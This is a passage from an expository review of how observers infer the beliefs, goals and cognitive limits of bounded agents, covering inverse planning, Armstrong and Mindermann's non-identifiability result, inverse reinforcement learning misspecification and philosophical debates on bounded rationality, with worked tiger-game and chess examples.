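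The conditions in these simulations were favourable, since the agents forgot exactly as the program's model specified and the true rate was always one of its eleven candidate values. An error of 0.0087 would result from putting about 91% probability on the correct value and 9% on its neighbour. The simulations show that behaviour in this maze contains enough information to recover the rate of forgetting when the rest of the model is right, but not how well the method would work on a person, whose memories might fade at different rates or change into false ones. Zhu and colleagues say their model of memory is probably too simple for realistic agents.

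They also tested whether knowing the rate is useful. A simulated assistant watched the agent and could remind it of what it had seen, for a small penalty, or tell it where to go, for a larger one. The assistant learned to leave agents with good memories alone and to give more reminders to moderately forgetful ones. Agents with θ of 0.9 or more would forget a reminder almost immediately, so the assistant relied more on direct advice for them. An assistant that attributed all the agents' errors to random noise would have no basis for choosing between the two kinds of help.

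### Inferring what someone ignores

A driver who skids on a patch of ice may have seen it but paid no attention to it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* adds habits of attention to the model of Ho and colleagues, in which people plan with only some of the objects in front of them. For example, someone who learnt to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice by default, while someone from southern California may overlook it even when it matters.

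If C is the set of objects that the driver takes into account, the probability that she plans with C is

P(C) ∝ exp(VOR(C) + Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(C))

VOR(C) is the value of planning with C, minus the cost of attending to each object. φᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in C, such as patches of ice, and λᵢ is the driver's bias towards noticing that type. A negative λᵢ means she tends to ignore objects of that type. The observer knows the road, the rewards and the possible types of bias, and infers the values of λ from the driver's route. Because the observer can't see which objects she considered, the probability of a route is an average over every possible C.

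The first test used a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and ice. Drivers earned 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 10 for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and sampled 125 drives for each. They recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but had more difficulty with the bias about parked cars.

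Parked cars are too important to ignore. If planning with a parked car in mind is worth 60 points more than planning without it, a driver with a bias of −50 against noticing parked cars would still take it into account more than 99.99% of the time. So would a driver with no bias or a positive one. They would all take the same route, so an observer couldn't tell which driver had which bias. If noticing a cone is worth only 5 points, a driver with no bias will notice it 99% of the time and a driver with a bias of −50 almost never will. An observer therefore learns more about a driver's attention from objects that matter less to her.

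The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to test whether a driver who overlooks ice could be explained instead as one who enjoys driving on it. They simulated 100 drives by someone who tended to overlook ice, then looked for the rewards that best explained the driving. The explanation could include a bonus for driving on ice, a further bonus for ice between cones, random errors and impatience. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the best reward-based imitation mostly crossed the first, was more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. So at least in this scenario, the rewards they considered couldn't replace a lack of attention as an explanation. It is harder to say whether false beliefs, unusual goals and limits can be told apart in general.

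The second test used ten scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, including motorway merges and lane changes. The biases concerned how other vehicles were moving, such as whether they were on a collision course with the driver's own car. The researchers simulated 215 drivers and could recover their biases from about 12 minutes of driving each. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, but each simulated driver planned with a single other vehicle in mind for the whole scene. A real driver's attention shifts as the traffic changes, and an observer may not know in advance whether she is in a hurry. The researchers leave modelling these shifts, and inferring attention and rewards together, to future work.

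## Can false beliefs, unusual goals and shallow planning be told apart?

The inference studies inferred one or two things about the agent and assumed the rest. Zhu and colleagues' program, for example, inferred a rate of forgetting but was given the maze, the rewards and the form of forgetting. An observer who is unsure of all of these at once may find that several quite different explanations fit everything an agent does.

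### Four players who open too early

Suppose a player in the one-shot tiger game always opens a door at a lead of two, although the best policy is to wait for a lead of three. She might have a false belief, an unusual goal, a habit of shallow planning or a poor memory.

| Explanation | Opens at a lead of (tiger costs 100) | Opens at a lead of (tiger costs 1,000) | Opens at a lead of (tiger costs 100, written tally) |
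|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks her hearing is 95% accurate | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Listening costs her 2 instead of 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| She considers at most two more sounds | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| She can't remember a lead above one | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the original game, all four players open at a lead of two. The player who trusts her hearing too much thinks opening is worth 9.70, while listening again could bring her at most 9. For the player who dislikes listening, opening is worth 6.68 and listening 6.36. The shallow planner values listening at only 5.68. The forgetful player opens because she cannot both record a lead of two and keep listening.

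Raising the penalty for meeting the tiger to 1,000 separates some of them. At a lead of two, the overconfident player values opening at 7.21 and listening at 8.73, so she waits for a lead of three. The player who dislikes listening waits for a lead of four, because at three she values opening at 4.48 and listening at 6.09.

The shallow planner behaves as before. Two more sounds can at worst bring the lead back to zero, where both doors are equally good. Nothing she imagines hearing would make her prefer the other door, so listening seems useless to her however large the penalty is. In fact, opening at a lead of two is now worth −20.5.

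The forgetful player doesn't change either, as long as she never randomises. If she used the coin strategy described earlier, she would do best to open after about 23% of second agreeing sounds, down from 77% in the original game. A written tally distinguishes her from the shallow planner because it lets her wait for a lead of three. It gives the other players no new information, since they already know the lead.

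The observer can tell the explanations apart in these experiments because it started with only four. If the penalty for listening could be any number, the overconfident player would behave just like a player who knows exactly how good her hearing is but has a penalty of 6 for each sound.

| Penalty for meeting the tiger | Overconfident player opens at | Player for whom listening costs 6 opens at |
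|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 6 |

An observer who tries only the first three penalties will see no difference between the two players, but they differ at some penalties in between. At 5,000, for example, the overconfident player opens at a lead of three, while her double waits for four. They always differ at very large penalties, because both then need a lot of evidence and the overconfident player thinks each sound provides more of it than her double does.

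Even when the observer has the right kind of explanation, a range of parameter values may fit the data. For example, any listening cost between about 1.75 and 3.10 makes a player open at a lead of two in the original game and at a lead of four when the penalty is 1,000. Krishnamurthy argues that observers should expect this and report the whole set of utility functions that fit, because a single best estimate isn't useful when many fit equally well.

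### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and limits. The observer looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. To make this task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume, as McGregor and colleagues do, that the observer knows the entire policy.

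Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits. Given any R, the observer can choose a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, and they build some especially simple pairs in the same spirit:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces π whatever she wants.
- The person gets a reward of 1 whenever she does what π prescribes and 0 otherwise, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
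- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 otherwise, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The second pair makes her a perfect planner, since following π also earns the most reward in the long run. It resembles the trivial attributions of an environment and a goal, but here the observer varies the planner and keeps the environment fixed.

If a sensible pair (p, R) fits a player's choices, so does (−p, −R), where −p is a planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. In the tiger game, the second pair describes a player who wants to meet the tiger, likes losing points to listen and hates winning 10, but always chooses as if she wanted the reverse. Changing the penalty or giving her a tally can't show which pair is right, because the two minus signs cancel in every version of the game.

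The choice between the twins matters for helping the player, though not for predicting her, because an assistant who believed in the perverse twin would lead her to the tiger. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show how badly an assistant could do. For any policy it follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour can't rule that reward function out.

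Some ambiguity is less harmful. A player who loses 2 points for listening acts exactly like one who loses 1 point but cares half as much about both the prize and the tiger. No choice within the game can distinguish them, but an assistant could use either description because all plans rank in the same order under both.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planning method and a goal, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't lead to the right one.

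Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The trivial pairs are the policy plus a few instructions, such as "output this whatever the reward" or "take the action with the highest reward", so they are about as simple as any pair can be. For example, if the shortest program for someone's policy had 10,000 bits, a trivial pair might need 10,100.

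This remains true if psychologists find a short, elegant theory of what people want and how they plan. A program can compute the policy from that theory and then wrap it in a trivial pair, which makes the program only slightly longer. The negated version of the theory, in which people want the opposite and plan against what they want, is only two minus signs longer than the original.

The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the sensible pair is a single character and everything else is very long. The proof therefore assumes a language that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers, in a few instructions. Counting running time as well as program length still doesn't make simplicity enough to identify the sensible pair, because the planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the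 policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for a stronger claim, which they don't prove, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the trivial ones. A sensible pair has to separate what a person wants from her biases, and state how large each bias is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy specifies what people would pay in each case, but not which part of the price is a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures. But the weaker result already shows that an observer can't rely on simplicity.

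### The same problem in economics

Economists met a version of this problem when they tried to infer people's preferences from sequences of choices, such as when to replace a car. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review this work together with the machine-learning research on the same question. Economists usually assume that people optimise and that apparent randomness comes from influences on their choices that the observer can't see. With a standard assumption about those influences, this leads to the noisy choice rule, so

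log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s) = β[Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]

Here π(a | s) is how often people choose a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of choosing a, including everything that follows. The data determine the differences between values but not the values themselves, and they don't show how much of each difference comes from immediate reward.

With three states and two actions, the observer learns three numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. But the observer has to infer six rewards, twelve free transition probabilities and a discount factor, or 19 unknowns in all. Rawat and Rust credit several papers with showing that behaviour alone doesn't determine these unknowns, including one by Rust in 1994 and one by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002.

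One reward function fits any behaviour in which every action has some chance. With β = 1, it is

R(s, a) = log π(a | s)

If someone chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the actions' rewards are log 0.8 = −0.22 and log 0.2 = −1.61. The value of every state, including the benefit from the unseen influences, is then log(0.8 + 0.2) = 0. Any other probabilities also give 0, because they sum to 1. Since no future is better than any other, the person would choose with the same probabilities whatever she believed about the consequences of her actions and however far ahead she planned.

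Other rewards fit only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a commuter walks north over a bridge to her office, and each step has a reward of −1. An observer can add a bonus of 4 for stepping onto the bridge and subtract 4 for stepping off. These changes cancel over a whole trip, so without discounting, the altered rewards predict the same route. Suppose the bridge then closes, and walking north leaves her where she is. If the observer attached the bonus to the action of walking north, she now seems to gain 3 each time she walks into the barrier.

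Economists often get around this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities. This excludes false beliefs. They may also assume that they know the reward for one action in every state. One study of people reading serial fiction set the reward for quitting to zero to infer how much readers enjoyed each chapter. If quitting bothers readers who want to know how the story ends, the inferred enjoyment will be wrong, even though the model fits their behaviour perfectly.

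When an agent's goal is obvious, an observer can take it as given and infer the agent's beliefs. In a study of professional tennis, Rust and colleagues set the server's payoff at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They then inferred what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances, and attributed suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. That conclusion depends on servers planning well given what they believe. If servers reasoned badly from accurate beliefs, the method would still lead to the conclusion that their beliefs were distorted.

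### When the observer has the wrong planner in mind

Observers usually assume a planner, such as perfect optimisation or the noisy choice rule, and then infer the reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong that assumption can be before the inference fails. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have exactly the same best policies as the true one, and their stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

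The noisy choice rule meets the weaker standard, leading to the right optimal policies, as long as the agent's most frequent actions in every state are the best ones, however her mistakes are distributed. To meet the stronger standard, the observer can be wrong only about β. An observer who assumes perfect optimisation fails even the weaker standard if that assumption is at all wrong.

The shallow tiger player violates the condition for the noisy choice rule, because at a lead of two she always opens when she should listen. An observer who assumes she plans well and has accurate beliefs will conclude that listening costs her between 1.75 and 7.82, when the true cost is 1. If the observer then watches her play with a penalty of 1,000, the observer will infer a cost of more than 16. No single cost fits both games, so the observer can tell that something in the model is wrong.

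Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models is robust to errors about the discount factor or about how actions change the world. The discounting result surprised them because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily. But their criteria require exact agreement, and they expect an almost correct discount factor to lead to similar, though not identical, conclusions about which policies are best. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they also measure how much ambiguity remains when the model is right.

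*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether a small mistake in the model leads to a proportionally small mistake in the inferred reward. In the tiger game, the mistake in the reward may be disproportionately large. Suppose a player thinks her hearing is 90% accurate, gets a reward of −1 each time she listens, and opens a door once she has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. An observer who assumes she knows her true accuracy, 85%, will infer that her reward for listening is −1.75 or lower. The observer is then wrong about her belief by five percentage points and about her reward for listening by at least 75%.

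### What could settle the question

Each way of reducing the ambiguity brings in an assumption that the agent's behaviour can't confirm by itself.

Varying the stakes or the environment is the most familiar remedy. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, if an agent's beliefs and way of planning are taken as given, observing it in two sufficiently different environments determines its rewards up to a constant. In the tiger game, higher stakes helped because each player kept the same beliefs, tastes and planning depth. But people may think harder when more is at stake. If a shallow planner looked further ahead once the penalty reached 1,000, she would wait for a lead of four, like the player who dislikes listening.

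An observer can also relieve a suspected limit and see what changes, as with the written tally. This works if the aid affects only that limit. A player who has to write down every sound may also slow down and plan more carefully, which would make her improvement weaker evidence that memory was the limit.

The shallow planner and the overconfident player would both open at a lead of two in the original game, but response times might tell them apart. A player who takes longer when the observer raises the penalty may be considering more possibilities, or she may only be nervous. To tell which, the observer needs a theory of how thinking affects response time, and that theory is part of the planner the observer is trying to infer.

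The observer could ask the player how accurate her hearing is. Her answer is useful if she is honest and knows which belief she acts on. People are less reliable when describing their own rationality and values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people overlook their own biases and that the order of questions changes how they assess their values.

Offering an agent a bet often reveals its beliefs better than asking about them. After the player hears a single sound, the observer offers her a side bet that the tiger is where the sound indicated. She wins 1 if the sound was right and loses 9 if it was wrong, so the bet is worth taking only if she thinks her hearing is more than 90% accurate. The overconfident player should accept, and her double, who knows it is 85% accurate, should refuse. Neither has to listen again, so the penalty for listening doesn't affect their choices. The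 bet is also simple enough for a limited planner to decide correctly whether to accept it, although the observer still has to assume that the player wants to win and isn't especially averse to risk.

Calibration uses tasks where the observer already knows the goal. If a player's choices in several games with known payoffs show that she looks two rounds ahead, the observer can assume the same depth in a new game and infer what she wants there. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's planners from data. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this work relied either on training examples of this kind or on the assumption that the planner is close to the noisy choice rule. Calibration works only if the player wants the payoffs in the known tasks and plans the same way in the new one. If the observer were wrong about what she wants in the known tasks, a perverse player would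 go unnoticed.

Looking inside an agent can give evidence about its goals that its policy doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls. If she wants money, she may have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she may have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. These opposite goals lead to the same choice. Her reasoning would reveal which one she has, since it relies on the cards in the first case and on Bob's behaviour in the second. But the observer has to know which of her unlabelled internal states represent the cards and which represent Bob.

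We would normally decide between these explanations by watching Alice play other hands, such as one where she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we already rely on "normative assumptions" about what people want and what counts as a reasonable mistake. One such assumption, "Nobody wants to meet the tiger", rules out the perverse twin. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions, though shared assumptions can still be false.

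Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult in practice to derive them from evolution, by assuming that people's planning made the best use of limited brains in the environments where those brains evolved. This approach also requires people's goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they think is clearly false.

Strong assumptions can still lead to good predictions. Rawat and Rust point to field experiments in which economists fitted a model to a control group and then correctly predicted how the treatment group would respond. Such a success is evidence against explanations that predict a different response, such as those that fit only in the old environment, but not against a perverse twin, which makes the same predictions. Rawat and Rust also find relatively little work that adapts either field's methods to infer the rewards of limited agents, or that determines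 whether suboptimal behaviour comes from an inability to optimise or from irrational beliefs.

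## How realistic should the standard for a limited agent be?

A club chess player has a forced win that starts with a queen sacrifice and takes four moves. She looks two moves ahead, sees only that she would lose her queen, and plays a safe move that leads to a draw. Her move was a mistake compared with perfect play, but it may have been the best choice available to a player who looks only two moves ahead.

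Perfect play is a simple standard because it is the same for everyone and the rules of chess determine whether a move meets it. But nobody meets it for long, so it doesn't separate a careless mistake from one that almost any club player would have made. A standard that allows for a player's limits can separate them, but the observer then has to know a good deal about the player's memory, training and time. Each added limit also leaves fewer moves that count as mistakes.

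Icard (2023) notes in *Resource Rationality* that some researchers use "bounded rationality" to mean the study of how far people fall short of an ideal, while others use it to mean a separate standard suited to agents with limited resources.

### A class with one member

The agent's policy π is boundedly optimal if U(π) ≥ U(π′) for every policy π′ in the constrained class T, where U measures how well a policy does in the attributed problem. Now suppose that T contains only π.

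- The only comparison left is U(π) ≥ U(π).
- This is always true, so the agent is optimal whatever it does.

The argument applies whatever the goal, so the chess player's policy is optimal whether she wants to win, draw or lose. Requiring her attributed beliefs to update consistently doesn't fix this. Splicing π with itself gives π again, so this class is closed under splicing and meets McGregor and colleagues' condition for consistent updating.

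Larger classes have a milder form of the problem. A policy that is optimal in one class is also optimal in any smaller class that still includes the policy. Adding a limit can therefore turn a mistake into optimal behaviour but never the reverse, so an observer who keeps adding limits will always reach a class in which the agent behaved optimally.

Icard considers triviality the most serious threat to any method that explains behaviour as optimal. He answers that the problem, the class and the costs must be plausible on other grounds. The behaviour itself can't show that they are plausible because, as Lieder and Griffiths point out, infinitely many mechanisms could have produced it.

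An agent's performance on other tasks can provide evidence of its limits. If the chess player solves nearly all two-move puzzles but almost none of the longer ones, the observer has a reason, independent of the game she drew, to assume she looks only two moves ahead. The way an agent is built is also evidence of its limits. An engineer can look up how much memory a machine has, but a neuroscientist has to estimate what brain tissue can do and how much energy it uses. Intervening on a system could also show that it doesn't use a resource in the way a model assumes. Icard notes that such methods are still largely out of reach for brains but have made progress on artificial networks. Finally, a claim that an agent makes the best use of its resources is more plausible if learning or evolution had a chance to produce that result.

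Psychology can justify a limit on the agent that would otherwise seem arbitrary. Christopher Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argued that we can't properly understand whether someone acts rationally without a theory of her memory. In one of his examples, a man holds a lit match near a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. He knows that flames ignite petrol, and he doesn't want to die. An observer who ignores memory has to deny one of these facts. But people recall only a small part of what they know at any moment, so the man may have failed to connect what he knows with what he wants.

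### Does having beliefs require rationality?

For Dennett and the philosopher Donald Davidson, rationality is part of what makes someone a believer. Suppose we say that a man believes it is raining, wants to stay dry and knows he has an umbrella, but he never takes it or does anything else to stay dry. Our description then explains nothing he does. Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) applies this to someone who speaks an unknown language. An interpreter can't work out what the speaker means without knowing what she believes, and vice versa, so the interpreter has to start by assuming that her beliefs are mostly true and consistent. On this view, no experiment could show that people are thoroughly irrational, because the experimenters would then have no grounds for attributing beliefs to them.

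This is a strong argument that believers need some rationality, but not that they need perfect rationality. Cherniak's book *Minimal Rationality* (1986) requires only that an agent take some of the actions that appear appropriate given its beliefs and desires, and draw some of the appropriate inferences. In an earlier paper, *Feasible Inferences*, he argued that an agent must be able to make some inferences, but that few generalizations about which ones are true of every possible agent. The chess player meets this condition because she protects her pieces and takes the wins she sees. But knowing that an agent meets it predicts very little about what the agent will do, because "some" doesn't specify which actions or inferences. Cherniak accepts that an observer also needs a psychological theory of which inferences the agent will make.

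Stephen Stich denies that attributing beliefs depends on rationality. In his example from 1981, a boy sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and gives 11 cents in change. When the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to look surprised and hand over two more cents. We explain his surprise by his belief that he had given the right change, even though this belief is inconsistent with what he knew about the price, the coin and subtraction. Stich later argued that we understand other people because they resemble us, including in their mistakes. Dennett replied that the more closely we look, the less clear it becomes what the boy believed. He may have misjudged the coin, the price, the sum or the change in his hand, and perhaps no fact determines which.

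Resemblance between observer and agent explains why a chess coach isn't surprised when a pupil overlooks a queen sacrifice, since coaches have overlooked them too. It is less useful for predicting what an octopus or a chess program will do. The assumption that an agent is rational also works for unfamiliar agents, but it predicts the wrong move whenever the best one is hard to find. Cherniak's condition avoids both problems if the observer can get the psychological theory it requires.

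### Does "ought" imply "can"?

People who agree on what it takes to have beliefs may still disagree about what a believer ought to do. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (Jennifer Carr, 2022) defends standards such as logical omniscience, which seem to conflict with the usual view that nobody ought to do the impossible. Carr uses an account of "ought" from linguistics, in which a claim about what someone ought to do depends on a ranking of possibilities from better to worse and on the circumstances we hold fixed. The person ought to do whatever they do in the best possibilities that those circumstances allow.

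In Carr's example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. At 5:40 she is still an hour away, so given where she is, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true under the same library rules. Similarly, the chess player ought to have sacrificed her queen, and given that she could see only two moves ahead, she ought to have played safe. The disagreement about "ought" and "can" is then about which limits to hold fixed.

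Carr argues that no single answer is privileged. We excuse people for forgetting things but call them irrational for overrating their own driving. Nearly everyone has both limits, and people can train their memories, so the difference isn't explained by forgetting being more universal or harder to improve. In ethics, we adjust for what the individual can do, so only someone with billions can have a duty to give billions away. We don't adjust standards of rationality this way, since a conspiracy theorist who can't help reasoning badly still counts as irrational. Carr concludes that convention or context decides which limits excuse us, and that only ideal standards avoid this dependence.

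The conventions can even be stricter than the ideal, which allows a reasoner to draw any valid inference in one step. Carr discusses a fictional mathematician who jumps straight from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares. Most people would call this a lucky guess, even though the inference is valid and will always lead from true axioms to a true conclusion.

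Icard agrees that, in one sense, a player with a winning strategy ought to play it, however hard it is to find. But a player with unlimited powers would not need to deliberate, so perfect play provides no guidance on when to think, what to write down or when to stop. His standard rates the program an agent runs by how well it does minus the resources it uses. A program is the best the agent can do only relative to given goals and limits, so the verdict depends on what the theorist holds fixed, as Icard openly accepts. He also doesn't require the agent to try to maximise anything, because trying may take more effort than it is worth.

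Some idealisations are harmless simplifications, and it matters whether ignoring an agent's limits is one of them. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, distinguishes reversible idealisations, which only change quantities, from irreversible ones. Letting the chess player see one more move ahead is a change of degree, but letting her see to the end of every game removes any reason to manage her clock. Nobody could learn good clock management by studying this unlimited player and then making a small correction. Tossing a coin also helps the absent-minded driver but never helps an agent without limits. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) similarly argues, in reply to Carr, that we have to check whether the central results about ideal thinkers also hold in other contexts.

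Carr is right that the ranking of moves doesn't determine which limits to excuse. But the choice needn't be arbitrary once we know what the evaluation is for. For example, a coach planning next month's lessons should treat as fixed the limits that a month of training can't change, though the coach could be wrong about which limits those are.

### What do limited thinkers gain by coming closer?

Julia Staffel also defends ideal standards, although she told the University of Colorado Boulder in 2021 that "it's impossible for human thinkers to be perfectly rational". Her book *Unsettled Thoughts* argues that being less irrational is still better, because the benefits of rationality come gradually. Liz Jackson's review of the book, *Settling the Unsettled*, explains that someone who half learns a language can already use it, whereas the second-best candidate for a job gets nothing.

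Suppose someone has a degree of belief of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. She will pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on each outcome and lose 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. If she lowers both numbers to 0.55, she loses only 10 cents, and her beliefs become more accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy squares the distance of each belief from the truth (1 or 0) and adds the results. By this measure, her inaccuracy falls from 0.52 to 0.505, again whatever the weather.

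Whether she becomes more accurate depends on how she changes her beliefs. If she changes them to 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain, they are perfectly coherent, but her inaccuracy rises to 1.62 if it stays dry. Staffel therefore claims only that certain ways of becoming more coherent guarantee more accuracy.

Plans can also get worse as they get closer to the ideal. If the chess player copied the perfect player's first move, she would lose her queen and still not see the win three moves away. Suppose she would guess the next move correctly one time in five and lose otherwise. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, the sacrifice would be worth 0.2 to her, while the safe move, which leads to a draw, would be worth 0.5. This supports Carr's warning that the second-best option need not be the one closest to the best, though it isn't a counterexample to Staffel's results, which concern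 degrees of belief.

Coherence may also require trade-offs. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, David Thorstad observes that incoherence in a rat is a noteworthy finding, whereas people hold incoherent beliefs all the time. If rationality were just coherence, the most sophisticated animals would be the least rational. He explains people's incoherence by the trade-offs that thinkers with scarce resources have to make.

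Staffel says her theory evaluates thinkers and doesn't tell them how to change their minds. Jackson finds this disappointing in a theory for people who aren't ideal. The difference between evaluating and guiding matters when two logic students meet an unfamiliar logical truth. One gives it a probability of 0.5, and the other is certain of it for no good reason. Staffel suggests that certainty is the rational attitude to have, but that only the first student holds their attitude rationally. Jackson objects that this requires everyone's evidence to fully support every logical truth, including those they could never work out.

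### Are attributed beliefs real?

If only perfect reasoners could have beliefs, no human would have any, and attributions of belief would at best be useful fictions. Cherniak saw this as a consequence of idealised conditions on belief. Anyone who thinks people really have beliefs therefore has a reason to prefer weaker conditions, but someone who regards attributions as tools for prediction can accept an idealised one as long as it predicts well.

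Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000) shows that we can't establish from an agent's choices alone that its beliefs really obey the laws of probability. Any agent who maximises expected reward with probabilities p can also be described as having degrees of belief b = 9p + 1, which run from 1 to 10, provided that we also say it subtracts 1 from each b and divides by 9 before weighing the rewards. After one sound in the tiger game, the two doors have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, so the alternative degrees of belief are 8.65 and 2.35. These break the laws of probability because they add up to 11, although the agent's degree of belief that the tiger is behind one door or the other is only 10. Yet under both descriptions, opening the door less likely to hide the tiger has an expected reward of −6.50.

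If beliefs are only a way of summarising behaviour, the two descriptions don't compete, and we can use whichever is more convenient. But evidence about the agent's inner workings might favour one of them if beliefs are real states.

Limited resources may give us a reason to expect an agent to have internal states that each track one fact and inform many decisions. Icard points out that an agent could in principle have a separate pathway from every possible input to the right response, but this would waste neural tissue and make it hard to learn from experience. Using one state for many decisions takes fewer resources. This doesn't show that such states obey Bayes' rule, but it suggests that they are really in the agent and not just a convenient way for an observer to describe it.

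### Five models compared

| Model | Limits it represents | What the observer must know and compute | Do attributed beliefs update consistently? | What counts as a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact POMDP with false beliefs | Missing or false information | Possible beliefs and goals, and an optimal plan for each | Yes, by Bayes' rule | A false belief, but never a failure of reasoning |
| Choice noise | Unreliable choice, whatever the cause | The same, plus the noise level β | Yes, because noise affects only the choice | Any action worth less than the best one |
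| Constrained class | Any limit that rules out policies, such as a small memory | Which policies are open to the agent, and the best of them | For some classes, but often not when memory is limited | Having a worse policy than another in the class |
| Priced thinking | Effort, time and attention | The price of each step of thought, and the best way to think at that price | Yes, if results of calculations count as observations | Thinking too much or too little for what is at stake |
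| Explicit algorithm with a budget | The limits of that algorithm, such as planning depth | The algorithm, and a run of it for each possible budget | Only if the algorithm updates them consistently | Nothing, until the observer adds a standard |

The models lower in the table aren't always harder to use. Finding the best policy in a class, or the best way to think, can be as hard as solving the original problem, whereas running a shallow search is easy. Using an explicit algorithm saves the observer computation but requires it to know more about how the agent thinks.

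### The missed win

An observer using an exact POMDP has to explain the chess player's safe move by a false belief about the game or an unusual goal. The sacrifice wins against every reply, so no belief about her opponent can make the safe move better. That leaves the explanations that she misread the board, misunderstood the rules or wanted a draw. All three look wrong if she can describe the position correctly and groans when someone shows her the win.

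Choice noise allows her to miss the win, but again the error rate doesn't depend on how hard the win was to find. With two moves to choose from and β at 6, the model predicts that she picks the draw about 5% of the time, even when the win takes only one move and she would almost never miss it.

With a constrained class, the standard depends on which policies the observer includes. If the class contains every player who looks two moves ahead, it also contains one who happens to have memorised this position and plays the sacrifice, and our player did worse than that player. The observer therefore has to limit what players have memorised as well as how far they look. Even then, the class provides a standard for our player's whole way of playing, not for this one move. A habit of sacrificing the queen whenever the position looks promising would have won this game but lost many others.

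If the standard takes the effort and time of thinking into account, whether a chess player was right to stop searching depends on where she meets the position. Suppose a search deep enough to find any forced win takes effort and clock time worth 0.02 of a point, and finding a win gains her 0.5 of a point. If one such position in fifty contains a win when it comes up in a game, searching gains 0.5 × 1/50 = 0.01 of a point on average, so she was right not to search. If she meets the same position in a puzzle book under the words "White to play and win", searching gains 0.5 of a point, and giving up after two moves is a mistake.

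An explicit algorithm gives the most direct explanation, that she searched two moves deep and the win was four moves deep. It predicts that next week she will find most two-move wins and miss longer ones. But it doesn't settle whether she should have looked further. Her coach can use the algorithm to work out which wins she is likely to miss, and still mark her answers against perfect play.
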